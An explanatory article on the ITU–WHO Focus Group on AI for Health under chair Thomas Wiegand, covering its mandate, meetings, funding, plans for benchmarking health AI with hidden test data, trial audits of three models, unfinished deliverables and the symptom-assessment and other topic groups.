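# The ITU–WHO Focus Group on AI for Health under Thomas Wiegand

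## The focus group, its mandate and its chair

The ITU–WHO Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health (FG-AI4H) was an open group of experts that worked from July 2018 to September 2023 on a standard way of assessing AI used in diagnosis, triage and treatment. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for information and communication technology, ran it jointly with another UN agency, the World Health Organization (WHO). Thomas Wiegand, a Berlin engineer known for his work on video compression, chaired it throughout. By the end, its members had completed 36 documents, set up 24 subgroups on particular health uses and built a prototype testing platform. None of the documents was an ITU standard, because focus groups cannot issue them.

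### What a focus group is

ITU's standardization sector, ITU-T, writes technical standards called Recommendations. Study groups of ITU members, mostly governments and companies, draft them. A focus group is a temporary body that a study group sets up to explore a topic quickly. Its main attraction is that it is also open to non-members, provided they come from an ITU member country and are willing to contribute.

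ITU's Recommendation A.7 sets the rules for focus groups. Under the draft revision in ITU's *Report of the third meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2024), the parent study group appoints the first chair, receives regular progress reports and decides on any extension. Without an extension, the focus group ends. ITU expects most focus groups to finish in nine to twelve months.

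Focus groups send their finished documents, called deliverables, to the parent group. The study group can turn a deliverable into a draft Recommendation, keep it as background or leave it alone. The text is not binding until the study group or, in this case, WHO adopts it. In *Focus groups* (2016), the version of the rules that applied to FG-AI4H, ITU acknowledged that study groups had often had to rework deliverables because the people who wrote them had no experience with technical specifications. FG-AI4H was likely to face the same problem because it set out to recruit doctors, regulators and machine-learning researchers.

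### Founding, mandate and term

The idea for the focus group came out of a session on health at the AI for Good Global Summit, an ITU event in Geneva, in May 2018. According to ITU's *Onboarding document*, a 2021 guide for newcomers, participants agreed that standards for health AI would need specialists from both ITU and WHO. Two months later, ITU's Study Group 16, which is responsible for multimedia coding and e-health, met in Ljubljana. ITU posted a first draft of the terms of reference, based on two written contributions, on 10 July and a third revision the next day (ITU, 2018). The study group approved the text on 20 July and appointed Wiegand as chair.

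ITU's *FG-AI4H Terms of Reference* (2018) start from a gap between research and practice. Machine-learning systems had begun to match human accuracy on some tasks, such as recognising skin diseases, and could help most where doctors are scarce. Yet health services rarely used them at a global scale, for business, legal, technical and other reasons. *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (Salathé, Wiegand and Wenzel, 2018), the paper that introduced the group, identifies a more specific obstacle: the algorithms are so complex that it is hard to tell a good product from a bad one, which makes it hard to assign responsibility or build trust.

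Study Group 16 set eight goals. Four of them concern testing:

- to find out which parts of a benchmarking framework could become standards (benchmarking means running different systems on the same task and data and scoring them by the same measures);
- to create a technical framework for assessing and validating algorithms;
- to develop open benchmarks intended to become international standards;
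- to work out an evaluation process together with WHO.

The group was also to host a global dialogue, help WHO with national guidance, collect feedback from AI in clinical use, and document its work openly enough for outsiders to examine the benchmarks. The terms of reference ruled out standardizing the algorithms. Salathé and colleagues added that the group would not standardize medical data formats or set performance criteria for hardware. ITU's *Report of FGAI4H Meeting A* (2018) shows that the goal on national guidance soon needed correcting. Participants read it as a task for the focus group, and the meeting settled that WHO would produce the guidance and the group would only help.

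The group had two years from its first meeting, in September 2018. In ITU's *FG-AI4H progress report to SG16* (2020), Wiegand told Study Group 16 that "two years has been too short a time" to gather enough experts and outside support, and that getting enough topic groups ready to validate the framework would take two more. ITU agreed to that extension in June 2020. In January 2022 the group asked for another two years, to September 2024, but Study Group 16 granted only one. It also wanted an action plan for finishing on time and a platform other than a focus group for any later work (ITU, 2022), evidently so that a temporary body would not become permanent. FG-AI4H closed on 30 September 2023, and a successor that ITU and WHO had launched that July with the World Intellectual Property Organization took over its work.

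### Wiegand and his case for standards

Wiegand registered for the first meeting as executive director of the Heinrich Hertz Institute (Fraunhofer HHI) in Berlin, part of Germany's Fraunhofer network of applied research institutes. He was also a professor at the Technical University of Berlin. He already knew Study Group 16, having helped to lead its joint work with the standards bodies ISO and IEC on the H.264 video-compression standard.

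Wiegand first made his case publicly at the opening workshop in September 2018, in a talk titled *ITU / WHO Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health*. He began with the shortage of health workers, which an ageing population would make worse, and the spread of smartphones, which could bring AI to patients. He proposed a contest in which the group would collect test cases with confirmed diagnoses, keep some of them private, agree on measures and "let the AI algorithms compete". He spent much of the talk recruiting participants, suggesting that data owners might see their collection become the reference set for a disease and that the evaluation might offer developers a "path to world-wide adoption", since governments, regulators and insurers could use the results.

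A year later, in slides from September 2019 that ITU has published, he drew directly on video coding. He showed that H.264 accounted for 55% of all bytes on the internet and its successor H.265 for 7%, then asked how AI for health could reach the same worldwide scale. His answer was quality control through evaluation standards, perhaps with a repository of tested health apps. The comparison is limited because a video standard spreads when every device that follows it can play the same files. FG-AI4H meant to standardize the test, not the product, so a good score would not by itself make anyone install the software. Wiegand seems to have seen some of this. Near the end of the talk he asked whether that was it and answered "No, not even close". Terms for using patients' data and licensing the apps still had to be settled, and the group's process would supply only one component of quality control,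 with further steps that depended on the disease and the country.

By December 2022, when the group met in Douala, Cameroon, benchmarking had become one part of a larger programme. *Introduction to ITU/WHO Focus Group on AI for Health* (Wiegand, 2022) divided the work into guidance documents, assessment software, and implementation in countries. Wiegand still cited the staff shortage, now with an emphasis on poorer countries, but he described health care and its regulation as a matter for continuing dialogue among medicine, government, ethics and research. The group had produced more than 1,000 pages of guidance, while the software was still under development. The shift in his argument may therefore reflect what the group had found easier to produce as much as any change of mind.

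As chair, he ran the plenary meetings, submitted the progress reports to Study Group 16 and put his name to the texts that explained the project: the 2018 paper, a 2019 commentary in *The Lancet* and a 2020 white paper. At the first meeting, he asked contributors to write their abstracts in neutral language, without marketing. His institute did much of the administration. Markus Wenzel of Fraunhofer HHI led the working group on operations from the start, and his colleague Eva Weicken later joined him in leading it. At the last meeting, Wiegand credited them both with keeping the organization going.

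### How the work was organized

Six vice-chairs were serving with Wiegand when the focus group ended. Ramesh Krishnamurthy and Sameer Pujari came from WHO. The others were Naomi Lee, first of *The Lancet* and later of Britain's health-guidance body NICE; Manjula Singh of the Indian Council of Medical Research; Shan Xu of CAICT, a Chinese state research academy for telecommunications; and Stephen Ibaraki, of the computing society ACM and the investment firm REDDS Capital. The management team met every week.

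Seven working groups dealt with matters common to all health uses: ethics, regulation, clinical evaluation, data handling, assessment methods, operations, and outreach. WHO's Andreas Reis led the ethics group. Lee led the regulation group, with vice-chairs from the agencies that approve medical products in Germany, China and India and an observer from the European Medicines Agency. The regulation group also had a vice-chair from the US Food and Drug Administration in January 2022, but the final list of officers, in ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health* (2025), includes no one from the agency.

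The 24 topic groups each took one use of AI in health, such as malaria detection, and tried to apply the working groups' guidance to it. Anyone could propose a new topic by answering eleven questions in writing and presenting the idea at the next plenary. Members submitted input documents, discussed them, and decided by consensus which to adopt. Participants at the first meeting were confused about the working method, and the group used snakebite identification as a practice case.

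Volunteers did nearly all of this, and ITU recorded at that same meeting that nobody could mandate the choice of topics. Coverage therefore depended on the interests of whoever joined and stayed, rather than on how much harm each disease does. Relying on volunteers also gave companies a large role. Competing firms worked together in topic groups, and staff of Ada Health, a German company with a symptom-assessment app, led the topic group on symptom assessment and co-chaired the working group on clinical evaluation. The group had recognised the problem of competing interests early. In September 2018 it took up WHO's declaration-of-interests form as a model for its own, because WHO would find it easier to adopt results from experts who had disclosed their interests.

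### Meetings, participants and money

FG-AI4H held 19 full meetings, most of them with a workshop attached. ITU gives these attendance figures in its final report:

| Meeting | Place | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Geneva | September 2018 | 103 |
| B | New York | November 2018 | 137 |
| C | Lausanne | January 2019 | 139 |
| D | Shanghai | April 2019 | 61 |
| E | Geneva | May–June 2019 | 62 |
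| F | Zanzibar | September 2019 | 153 |
| G | New Delhi | November 2019 | 194 |
| H | Brasilia | January 2020 | 99 |
| I | Online | May 2020 | 132 |
| J | Online | September–October 2020 | 95 |
| K | Online | January 2021 | 139 |
| L | Online | May 2021 | 110 |
| M | Online | September 2021 | 127 |
| N | Online | February 2022 | 120 |
| O | Berlin | May–June 2022 | 84 |
| P | Helsinki | September 2022 | 158 |
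| Q | Douala | December 2022 | 175 |
| R | Cambridge, USA | March 2023 | 122 |
| S | Geneva | July 2023 | 179 |

The numbers in the table are rough. For New Delhi, the 2020 progress report gives about 211 people in the room and 40 online, well above the table's 194. Its attendance list is mostly Indian, and many of the names appear only for the opening workshop. A large turnout in a host city did not mean many new people joined the work.

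Because of COVID-19, the focus group held its plenaries online from May 2020 to February 2022. These six meetings drew about 120 people on average, almost exactly the same as the eight before. Many participants continued to attend remotely after travel resumed. ITU's *Report of the 19th meeting (Meeting S)* (2023) lists 76 participants in Geneva and 103 online.

At the first virtual meeting, the members also agreed to launch an ad hoc group on digital technologies for COVID health emergencies. Shan Xu coordinated it with Ana Rivière Cinnamond of the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Its members reviewed how AI and other digital tools could help at each stage of an epidemic, considering later emergencies as well as COVID. The group produced one document, listed among ITU's FG-AI4H publications as *Guidance on AI and digital technologies for COVID health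 emergency*.

Participants in the first meeting were largely European. Of the 103 people on its list, 50 gave Switzerland as their country, many of them ITU or WHO staff, and only four gave an African country, two of whom joined remotely. Free remote access, meetings in Tanzania, India, Brazil and Cameroon, and travel funding helped to broaden participation. Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, pledged 274,000 Swiss francs, available from July 2019, mainly to bring medical and AI experts from low- and middle-income countries to meetings. By early 2020 the money had paid for nine experts to travel to Zanzibar, six to New Delhi, one to a technical workshop in Berlin and fifteen to Brasilia. It also covered some operating costs, including travel for the ITU staff who ran the secretariat.

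Botnar made two grants, which ITU says made possible the meetings with participants from poorer countries and the development of the group's assessment software. The FDA separately pledged US$150,000 for meetings of the working group on regulation, the first of which took place online in May 2020.

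## How the group planned to test health AI

The group developed the contest that Wiegand proposed at the opening workshop into a detailed plan, in which an independent organization would manage the hidden cases and the scoring. Developers already tested their own products, but each picked its own cases and measures, so nobody could compare the results. A shared test would also put no patients at risk, and the organizers could repeat it quickly whenever a developer updated its software.

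Wiegand, Krishnamurthy and colleagues announced the process in a *Lancet* commentary, *WHO and ITU establish benchmarking process for artificial intelligence in health* (2019). ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023) gives the fullest account. This document, numbered DEL 7, was approved in March 2023, six months before the group closed.

### From choosing a task to reporting a score

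A topic group begins by defining the task: the system's input, its intended output and what the output is for. In slides from January 2019, Wenzel (2019) wrote this as y = f(x), where x is the patient's data, such as an X-ray, and y is the diagnosis or treatment decision. The test compares y with the right answer, so a company need not reveal f, its algorithm. The topic group also sets the performance measures at this stage. Doctors take part because a measure that makes sense to an engineer may be irrelevant to patients.

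Next, the topic group collects cases, and specialists label each one with the correct answer. Fraunhofer HHI's *Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2019), a summary of the process, calls for cases from different sources to test whether a system works across populations and health services. Algorithms often do worse at a new hospital, presumably because its patients and scanners differ from those in the training data. In DEL 7, ITU warns that more data will not necessarily solve this. The organizers should first decide which patients the test is meant to represent and then look for the missing ones, such as women aged 70 to 80 who smoke. They will still miss factors nobody has thought of, so monitoring of systems already in use should inform the next round of test cases. ITU left open who would appoint the specialists, but noted that every field has rival schools of thought.

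Developers train their systems on their own data and any available public data, while the organizers keep the test data to themselves. ITU's *Data requirements* (2023), or DEL 5.1, treats an undisclosed test set for each use case as the core of the framework. Some machine-learning contests release the test images and withhold only the labels, but FG-AI4H wanted to withhold both. A developer with the images could pay doctors to label them and then tune the system to those cases. This overfitting would raise the score without making the system any better with new patients. Secrecy also protects the patients whose records are in the test set.

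To enter, a developer uploads the trained system, everything needed to run it and a written description. The platform first checks that the system is eligible; Salathé and colleagues suggested limits on running time and memory. The administrators can also cap the number of entries, because scores reveal information about even a hidden test set. A developer who enters many slightly different versions can see which changes raise the score and keep those. This is called leaderboard probing, and ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023), or DEL 7.2, tells organizers to check their measures against it in advance.

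The platform then runs each system in its own environment, with no connection to the internet or to rival systems, so that no system can send out the test data or copy a competitor's code. The system receives the cases without their labels. A separate program, which the system cannot access, compares the answers with the labels and calculates the scores.

The developer and the organizers would receive the results. Salathé and colleagues envisaged either a public ranking or a pass or fail, with different thresholds for software that advises a doctor and software that acts alone. Fraunhofer HHI recommended giving the same cases to a doctor, or to a doctor using the AI, for comparison. A system that did well would go on to clinical evaluation, the subject of DEL 7.4.

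The testing plan depends on a host that both hospitals and companies trust. ITU preferred a private data centre run by a "trusted third party", although renting cloud servers would be cheaper for a service that is busy mainly after deadlines. DEL 7 does not name a candidate to run the data centre.

### An invented example

Suppose a topic group has 1,000 hidden photographs of the retina, 100 of which show disease. A city hospital supplied 800 of the photographs, including 80 with disease, and a rural clinic supplied the other 200, including 20 with disease. Two systems, A and B, sort the photographs into diseased and healthy.

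Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that a system detects. System A detects 90 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 90%; system B detects 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy images that a system clears. System A clears 810 of the 900, or 90%, and system B clears 882, or 98%.

| Invented results | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all images | 90% (90 of 100) | 80% (80 of 100) |
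| Specificity, all images | 90% (810 of 900) | 98% (882 of 900) |
| Correct answers overall | 90% (900 of 1,000) | 96.2% (962 of 1,000) |
| Sensitivity, city hospital | 97.5% (78 of 80) | 80% (64 of 80) |
| Sensitivity, rural clinic | 60% (12 of 20) | 80% (16 of 20) |

System B gives more correct answers overall but misses twice as many diseased eyes. The overall figure is a poor guide because most of the images are healthy. A program that labeled every image healthy would get 900 right, the same as system A, without finding any disease. A screening service that mainly wants to avoid missing disease might therefore choose system A.

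That could be a mistake for the rural clinic. System A misses eight of the clinic's 20 diseased eyes, but the total doesn't show this because of the excellent result at the city hospital. The organizers would notice only if they had recorded where each image came from and reported the scores by site. Even then, 20 cases are too few to establish how well system A works at the clinic, since the 95% confidence interval around its 60% detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%. DEL 7 therefore says topic groups should consider whether they have enough cases for a statistically reliable result.

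### The Open Code Initiative

The working group on data handling started the Open Code Initiative (OCI) to build the software, and more than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals contributed. In its final report, ITU divides the work into six packages:

- The core package provides logins, permissions and storage for the other five.
- The data package stores medical data, keeps track of patients' consent and supplies the data in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records.
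- Experts use the annotation package to label cases, and organizers use it to assign the work.
- The training package lets developers train a model on data at several sites without moving the data.
- The evaluation package tests a model for bias, robustness and uncertainty, and helps to interpret its answers. It also has questionnaires on ethics and governance.
- The reporting package presents the results.

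ITU's web page for the project gives a different list of six packages. It omits the core and training packages but includes a "prediction" package for loading several models and running them side by side. Running models this way is the central operation in a benchmark, but the final report lists no package called "prediction". The developers may have moved the function into the evaluation package. Still, the final list looks more like a toolkit for building and checking one product than a system for comparing competing models.

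The group tried out parts of the system. Fraunhofer HHI's *First proof-of-concept benchmarking run presented in ITU/WHO Focus Group* (2019) reports that participants at the Geneva meeting in mid-2019 heard about a first trial benchmarking run on histopathology (the study of tissue samples). In January 2020, the group held a two-day workshop in Berlin to start on a test version of the platform. Fraunhofer HHI's *12th Meeting of the Focus Group on AI for Health* (2021) describes the OCI team as still preparing its "challenges", one of which involved classifying retinal images for signs of diabetic eye disease. A demonstration platform was online by that September.

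The topic groups on symptom assessment, falls and neurology also connected their work to the platform. ITU credits them with significant improvements to the packages for acquiring and annotating data, which are used well before any system is scored.

FG-AI4H does not appear to have run any public benchmark repeatedly as new systems came out. The histopathology trial is the only benchmarking run with a clear record, and ITU still described the platform as a proof of concept in its final report.

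### The trial audits

The group learned more from auditing individual models. In *ML4H Auditing* (ML4H stands for machine learning for health), Oala, Fehr and colleagues (2020) applied the group's draft guidance to three models. They put out a call for participants and chose developers who could share both a model and test data. One model looked for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Another identified Alzheimer's disease from brain measurements, age and gender, and the third classified white blood cells to help diagnose leukaemia.

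Each audit had four stages. The developers handed over the model and data, and the test engineers studied them using a questionnaire that the developers filled in, which covered topics such as intended use, training data and ethics. Developers took between half an hour and two hours to complete it, and told the engineers that it helped them review their own work. The engineers then ran technical tests and wrote up the results on a standard template.

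Some of the clearest problems were mismatches between a model's intended use and what it was built to do, rather than faults in the algorithms. The developers of the Alzheimer's model described it as a tool for clinical diagnosis, but it could only tell people with Alzheimer's from people with normal cognition. They had left out 1,472 of the 2,254 records in the two research datasets they shared because those people had mild cognitive impairment or some other status, though memory clinics see many such patients. They had not mentioned the exclusion in the questionnaire. They were working on including mild impairment, but this made the model significantly less accurate. Similarly, the retinopathy model's developers wanted to detect the disease early but had built the model only to separate diseased eyes from normal ones.

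To look for bias, the engineers compared error rates between groups of patients. Their software flagged any group whose error rate was less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times that of the largest group. The developers of the Alzheimer's model had not set aside any test data, so the engineers retrained it on 586 records and tested it on the other 196. It missed 15% of the Alzheimer's cases from one dataset and 31% from the other. The retinopathy model did worst with patients aged 70 or over, possibly because the data included few of them. The engineers could not run this test on the leukaemia model because its images came without patient information.

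They also tested the models on distorted input. The retinopathy model performed fairly well when brightness changed, but poorly when contrast changed or random noise was added. Some of the standard distortions, such as simulated frost, make little sense in medicine, and the available tools could not reproduce some that would matter, such as the changes in an ageing blood sample.

The audits suggest that the guidance could expose serious faults, at least when developers cooperated. They cannot show how common such faults are, because they covered only three models, whose developers had volunteered. The auditors were not independent, since the paper's co-authors included Wiegand and Christian Matek, who had published the leukaemia model. The engineers did not assess data quality, clinical benefit or performance at new sites. The audits also did not test the benchmarking plan, because they involved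 no hidden test data or competing systems.

A second round began in September 2021, with audit teams drawn from all the working groups. ITU's playbook for this round adds clinical, regulatory and ethical requirements to the technical ones.

### The documents that were never finished

ITU's *Overview of the FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023), or DEL 0, lists the group's planned documents and how far each had progressed. Of the documents on evaluation and use, the group completed three and archived the rest.

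| Document | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DEL 7 | Considerations for evaluating health AI | Completed |
| DEL 7.1 | Description of the evaluation process | Archived |
| DEL 7.2 | Technical testing | Completed |
| DEL 7.3 | Methods for assessing data and AI | Archived |
| DEL 7.4 | Clinical evaluation | Completed |
| DEL 7.5 | The assessment platform | Archived |
| DEL 8 | Scale-up and adoption | Archived |
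| DEL 9, 9.1, 9.2 | Applications and platforms, including mobile and cloud-based ones | Archived |

Of the unpublished documents, DEL 7.3 is probably the most serious loss. It was meant to explain how to choose and define the measures, and Oala and colleagues took their tests for bias, interpretability and robustness from a draft of it. DEL 7.2, which was published, covers how to run a test but refers readers to DEL 7.3 for the measures.

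The absence of DEL 7.1 and DEL 7.5 matters less, because DEL 7 outlines the evaluation process and gives the platform's requirements in some detail. DEL 7.1 stalled early. Its last draft dates from the New Delhi meeting in November 2019, and ITU at one point listed the editor's post as vacant.

DEL 8 and DEL 9 were to cover how health services take up a system after testing and extend it to more people, and how it reaches them through phones or cloud services. ITU's *Documents* (2022) records that the editors of both were still giving progress reports at the Helsinki meeting in September 2022, but DEL 8 seems never to have had a full draft. This part of the series would have described the route to worldwide adoption that Wiegand had promised developers.

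### Data that cannot leave the hospital

A central platform works only if hospitals can send it their test cases, which privacy law may forbid. DEL 7 describes two alternatives. One is to leave the AI system on the developer's computer and send it the cases over the internet. The topic group on symptom assessment chose this design, which suits companies that do not want to hand over their software. But the cases still leave the hospital, and the developer can keep them, so the organizers need new cases for every round and must test all competitors at the same time.

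The other option is federated benchmarking. The organizers send the model to each hospital, which runs it on local cases and returns only the results. The developer then has to trust the hospital, since someone there could copy the model or alter the images to make a competitor look bad. ITU recommended sealing the model in a software container and logging each use.

Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) showed in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* that this approach could work on a large scale. MedPerf is an open platform that companies, universities and hospitals built together. Each hospital converts its data to an agreed format, runs the models itself and shares only the scores. The organizers of a challenge on outlining brain tumours used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Participants complained of sparse documentation and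 unhelpful error logs, and hospitals still had to do the costly work of preparing their data. Despite these problems, MedPerf had by July 2023 put into practice an approach that FG-AI4H had only described that March.

### General-purpose language models

In its final report, ITU says that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became popular when the group was about to close and "were not addressed at all".

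DEL 7 assumes that a model does one or a few specific tasks, such as assigning a diagnostic code to an image. But a language model may summarise a patient's record, suggest a diagnosis and answer the patient's questions in a single conversation, and a good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. Many of its answers also have no single correct label. Because it may answer the same question differently each time, organizers would have to run each case repeatedly and report how much the answers varied.

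For chatbots, DEL 7.2 recommends using human raters and agreeing beforehand on how many to use and how to combine their opinions, because people judge the same answer differently. It does not say what the raters should look for, which is hard to decide when an answer can be accurate but incomplete, or correct but dangerous for a particular patient.

Keeping the test data secret is also harder. Companies offer some of these models only over the internet, so organizers cannot run them in a sealed environment or send them to a hospital. Karargyris and colleagues say that MedPerf can support such models, and they point to hosted services that guarantee compliance with health-privacy law. That may protect patients, but the test cases still go to an outside company's servers. To keep the benchmark fair, organizers would need either a binding promise that the company will not store the cases or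 train on them, or a constant supply of new cases.

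## The 24 topic groups and what they produced

The benchmarking plan left the medical decisions to the topic groups, and each had to write up its choices in a topic description document. Fifteen of the 24 groups finished theirs.

### From proposal to document

ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on Symptom assessment (TG-Symptom)* (2023) records how one group began. Ada Health proposed a test for symptom-checker apps at the first meeting, in September 2018, and the focus group accepted the topic two months later in New York. A British competitor, Healthily, had a similar idea. In January 2019 the focus group set up a topic group based on both ideas and named Henry Hoffmann of Ada its "topic driver", who coordinates the members and the writing. Martin Cansdale of Healthily became the second driver in 2022.

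ITU's *AI4H use cases* (2023) states that a topic description document must above all propose a procedure for benchmarking AI models on the group's task. The symptom group used a standard template to define the task and the current gold standard, usually a doctor's judgement, and to list the existing systems. Its members also reviewed earlier tests, specified the data, labels and scores for their own, and covered ethics and regulation. They updated the document for every plenary, and by July 2023 it was 202 pages long.

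### Which groups finished

ITU labelled a group "mature" if it had progressed far enough to deliver a document, and archived the rest.

| Outcome | Topic groups |
|---|---|
| Mature (15) | Dermatology, falls, malaria, maternal and child health, neurology, ophthalmology, outbreak detection, radiology, symptom assessment, tuberculosis, dentistry, endoscopy, musculoskeletal medicine, traditional medicine, point-of-care diagnostics |
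| Archived (9) | Cardiovascular disease, bacterial infection, histopathology, psychiatry, snakebite, chest CT, falsified medicine, diabetes, fertility |

ITU does not explain why any particular group stalled. The snakebite and histopathology groups stalled despite starting early. Snakebite had been the practice case at the first meeting, and histopathology was the subject of the first trial benchmarking run. The symptom group finished but lost most of its members. Of the 22 companies and nine independent contributors that belonged to it, three companies and two individuals were still active in 2023. ITU says that many of the companies had to turn to work on the pandemic when it began.

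The dental group also produced three further documents: a checklist for authors and reviewers of AI research, a core curriculum, and an ethics framework.

### Why symptom checkers are hard to compare

A symptom checker asks people about their symptoms, then suggests possible causes and where to seek care. The companies in the group included Ada, Healthily, Babylon Health, Infermedica, the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Inspired Ideas, a Tanzanian firm whose product is for health workers. Other providers, such as WebMD and the Mayo Clinic, did not join.

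The members' products differed in almost every respect that matters for a test. These five examples come from ITU's list, which was current in September 2023:

| Company | What the user enters | Conditions covered | Triage levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Health | Free text, then answers to questions | 1,382 | 8 |
| Healthily | Free text to a chatbot | More than 630 | 7 |
| Infermedica | Free text, answers to questions, lab results | 1,000 | 5 |
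| 1DOC3 | Free text, with related signs and medication | More than 750 | 5 |
| Isabel Healthcare | All symptoms at once, as free text | 6,000 | 3 |

An app cannot suggest a disease that is missing from its list, so the choice of test cases could determine which app scored best. The group therefore wanted to report results separately for different sets of conditions, ages and regions. It also rejected a single ranking, because a health ministry looking for a Swahili app that works offline and suits pregnant women would learn little from an overall score.

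For triage, the group reduced the companies' scales to three levels: self-care, primary care and emergency care. This made comparison possible but lost much detail. Ada has separate levels for seeing a doctor the same day and seeing one in two to three weeks, and both would presumably count as primary care. Isabel's scale has no level for self-care because the company assumes its users have already decided to seek help.

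The right answer was also hard to determine. ITU cites a study in which six experienced physicians all agreed on the correct triage for only 35% of the written cases. Asking more doctors to review each case would make the labels more reliable, but because their time is limited, they would produce fewer cases.

Diagnosis raises a different problem, which ITU illustrates with a fairly young patient who is having a heart attack. Based on the symptoms alone, a reasonable list of causes might give panic attack a 75% chance and heart attack 15%. This list would count as wrong if it were scored only on whether the true condition comes first. But simply rewarding lists that put the most likely condition first could fail to account for how dangerous a heart attack is.

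### The trial benchmark

The group deliberately began with a small problem. At a workshop in London in July 2019, its doctors drew up a model of 11 conditions related to abdominal pain, with 10 symptoms and one risk factor. They rated how common each condition was and how strongly each symptom was linked to it, and the software converted the ratings into probabilities between 0.3 and 0.9.

The software used this "London model" to invent patients. It picked an age and sex, then a condition, then symptoms that fitted the condition, leaving some symptoms out and marking others as "unsure". In one case, a 64-year-old woman had weight loss and sharp pain in the lower abdomen but no diarrhoea. The expected answers were inflammatory bowel disease and primary care. The doctors also wrote 12 cases by hand.

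A second workshop, in Berlin that October, produced a more realistic version. The London model had treated "sharp lower quadrant pain" as a separate symptom, and a full medical vocabulary built that way might need millions of entries. The "Berlin model" had one entry for abdominal pain and recorded details such as intensity separately. It also let risk factors change the odds of each condition, so that a male patient could not have an ectopic pregnancy.

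To avoid problems over intellectual property, the companies wrote "toy AIs", simple programs that worked only on the shared model, and entered these instead of their commercial products. The main scores measured how often a program put the right condition first, in its top three or in its top ten, and how often it chose the right triage level. Another score gave half a mark for triage that was one level out. A program therefore got half a mark for sending someone with an emergency to a family doctor, the same as for sending someone with a minor complaint there, although the first mistake is far more dangerous.

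The group presented these results in ITU's *Topic group "Symptom Assessment"* (2023), its slides for the final meeting:

| Toy program | Right condition first | In top three | In top ten | Right triage level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, version 1.2 | 79% | 91% | 98% | 89% |
| Ada, version 1.2, with cases in a standard medical format | 56% | 76% | 85% | 85% |
| Infermedica | 74% | 89% | 97% | 85% |
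| Healthily | 74% | 87% | 92% | 74% |
| Random choice | 4% | 8% | 11% | 18% |

These scores don't show how well the companies' real apps perform. The developers had built the programs for the same small model that generated most of the cases, so a high score mainly meant that a program had reproduced the model. The slides also omit the number of cases, so it is hard to tell whether the gap between 79% and 74% is meaningful.

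The comparison between the two Ada rows is more useful. For the second, the group converted the cases into FHIR, a format for health records, and SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, then added software to translate them back for Ada's program. The share of cases in which the program put the right condition first fell by 23 percentage points, probably because details were lost in the conversions. Its triage performance fell much less.

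ITU describes this encoding as "the actual challenge". Every company already had its own internal benchmark, but no company's AI could read another's cases. SNOMED CT, an obvious candidate for a common language, lacks many of the symptoms patients report themselves and is sometimes too imprecise about the rest. By 2023 the group expected language models to help, because doctors could write cases in ordinary language and each developer could use a model to convert them into its own codes.

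The trial also did not test how apps question patients. The toy programs received each case complete, whereas a real app has to ask for the facts. If it never asks whether a patient is pregnant, it may miss the right condition however good its medical knowledge is. The group meant to test this later.

In January 2020, a year after the focus group had set up the topic group, Wiegand said that the topic group was "actually cracking this nut", according to Ada's *Progress towards an MVP to globally benchmark AI symptom assessments*. This was too optimistic, as the topic group had still not reached its "minimal viable benchmarking", the first version meant to test real products, when the focus group closed.

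### What outside researchers asked for

While the group was still working, researchers at Imperial College London set out what a good test of symptom checkers would need. For *Online Symptom Checkers* (2022), Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and talked informally with developers and other researchers. They found that studies with apparently similar methods reached conflicting results, partly because they differed in the cases, the doctors who set the right answers, and the people who typed the cases into the apps.

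They proposed 15 requirements for a common standard. Several concern how many cases a test needs, what information each case must contain, where the cases come from and whether they represent the app's intended users. The researchers suggested that cases based on patients' own reports might be better than ones written by developers' doctors, who tend to describe textbook illness. The standard should also specify which doctors set the right answers and how to combine their opinions.

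For triage, they wanted a range of acceptable answers. Suppose the doctors decide that someone with ear pain should see a family doctor within three weeks, and the app recommends a pharmacist within one week. An exact comparison marks the app wrong, even though its advice may be safe and a sensible use of the health service. They also wanted minimum scores for accuracy and safety, and a count of both overcautious and dangerous advice, since sending too many people to hospital is also harmful.

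The topic group discussed many of the same points, including ranges for triage. However, its trial allowed only one correct triage level per case, had no pass mark, and used mostly invented patients.

Painter and colleagues also called for an independent organization to run a benchmark, and mentioned FG-AI4H as one attempt to develop such a process. They reported that most symptom checkers in Britain and the EU were in the lowest class of medical device, for which developers certify their own products. An independent benchmark would therefore have provided an outside check that most of these products lacked.

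### Radiology and malaria detection

Darlington Ahiale Akogo of minoHealth AI Labs, a Ghanaian company, led the radiology group. Rose Nakasi of Makerere University in Uganda led the group on malaria detection. ITU approved documents from both. Two other groups led by Africans, on cardiovascular disease and falsified medicine, were archived.

Image-based tasks such as reading an X-ray are in some respects easier to benchmark than symptom checking. The system gets the whole image at the start, so it does not have to decide what to ask, and it may only have to choose between two answers, such as cancerous or not. The right answer can still be uncertain. According to ITU, the symptom group learned from the imaging groups that specialists disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier readings.

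The radiology proposal was to test systems across regions, sexes and ages. Malaria detection is a narrower task because the main question is whether a patient has the parasite.

### Developers as leaders

About half of the groups had at least one driver from a company. Besides Ada and Healthily, Tencent Healthcare led the endoscopy group, the German drug company Merck KGaA led the fertility group, and Infervision, a Chinese maker of AI for medical scans, led the chest CT group. Tencent's group finished its document, but Merck's and Infervision's did not.

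There were good reasons to involve developers, who knew from their own testing where a benchmark could mislead. Test sets usually contain far too many rare diseases and too few colds, so the symptom group's developers recommended reporting a second score weighted by how common each condition is. Developers also controlled the systems the benchmark was supposed to test, and they did much of the work. Babylon hosted the first version of the trial platform, and company doctors helped write the cases.

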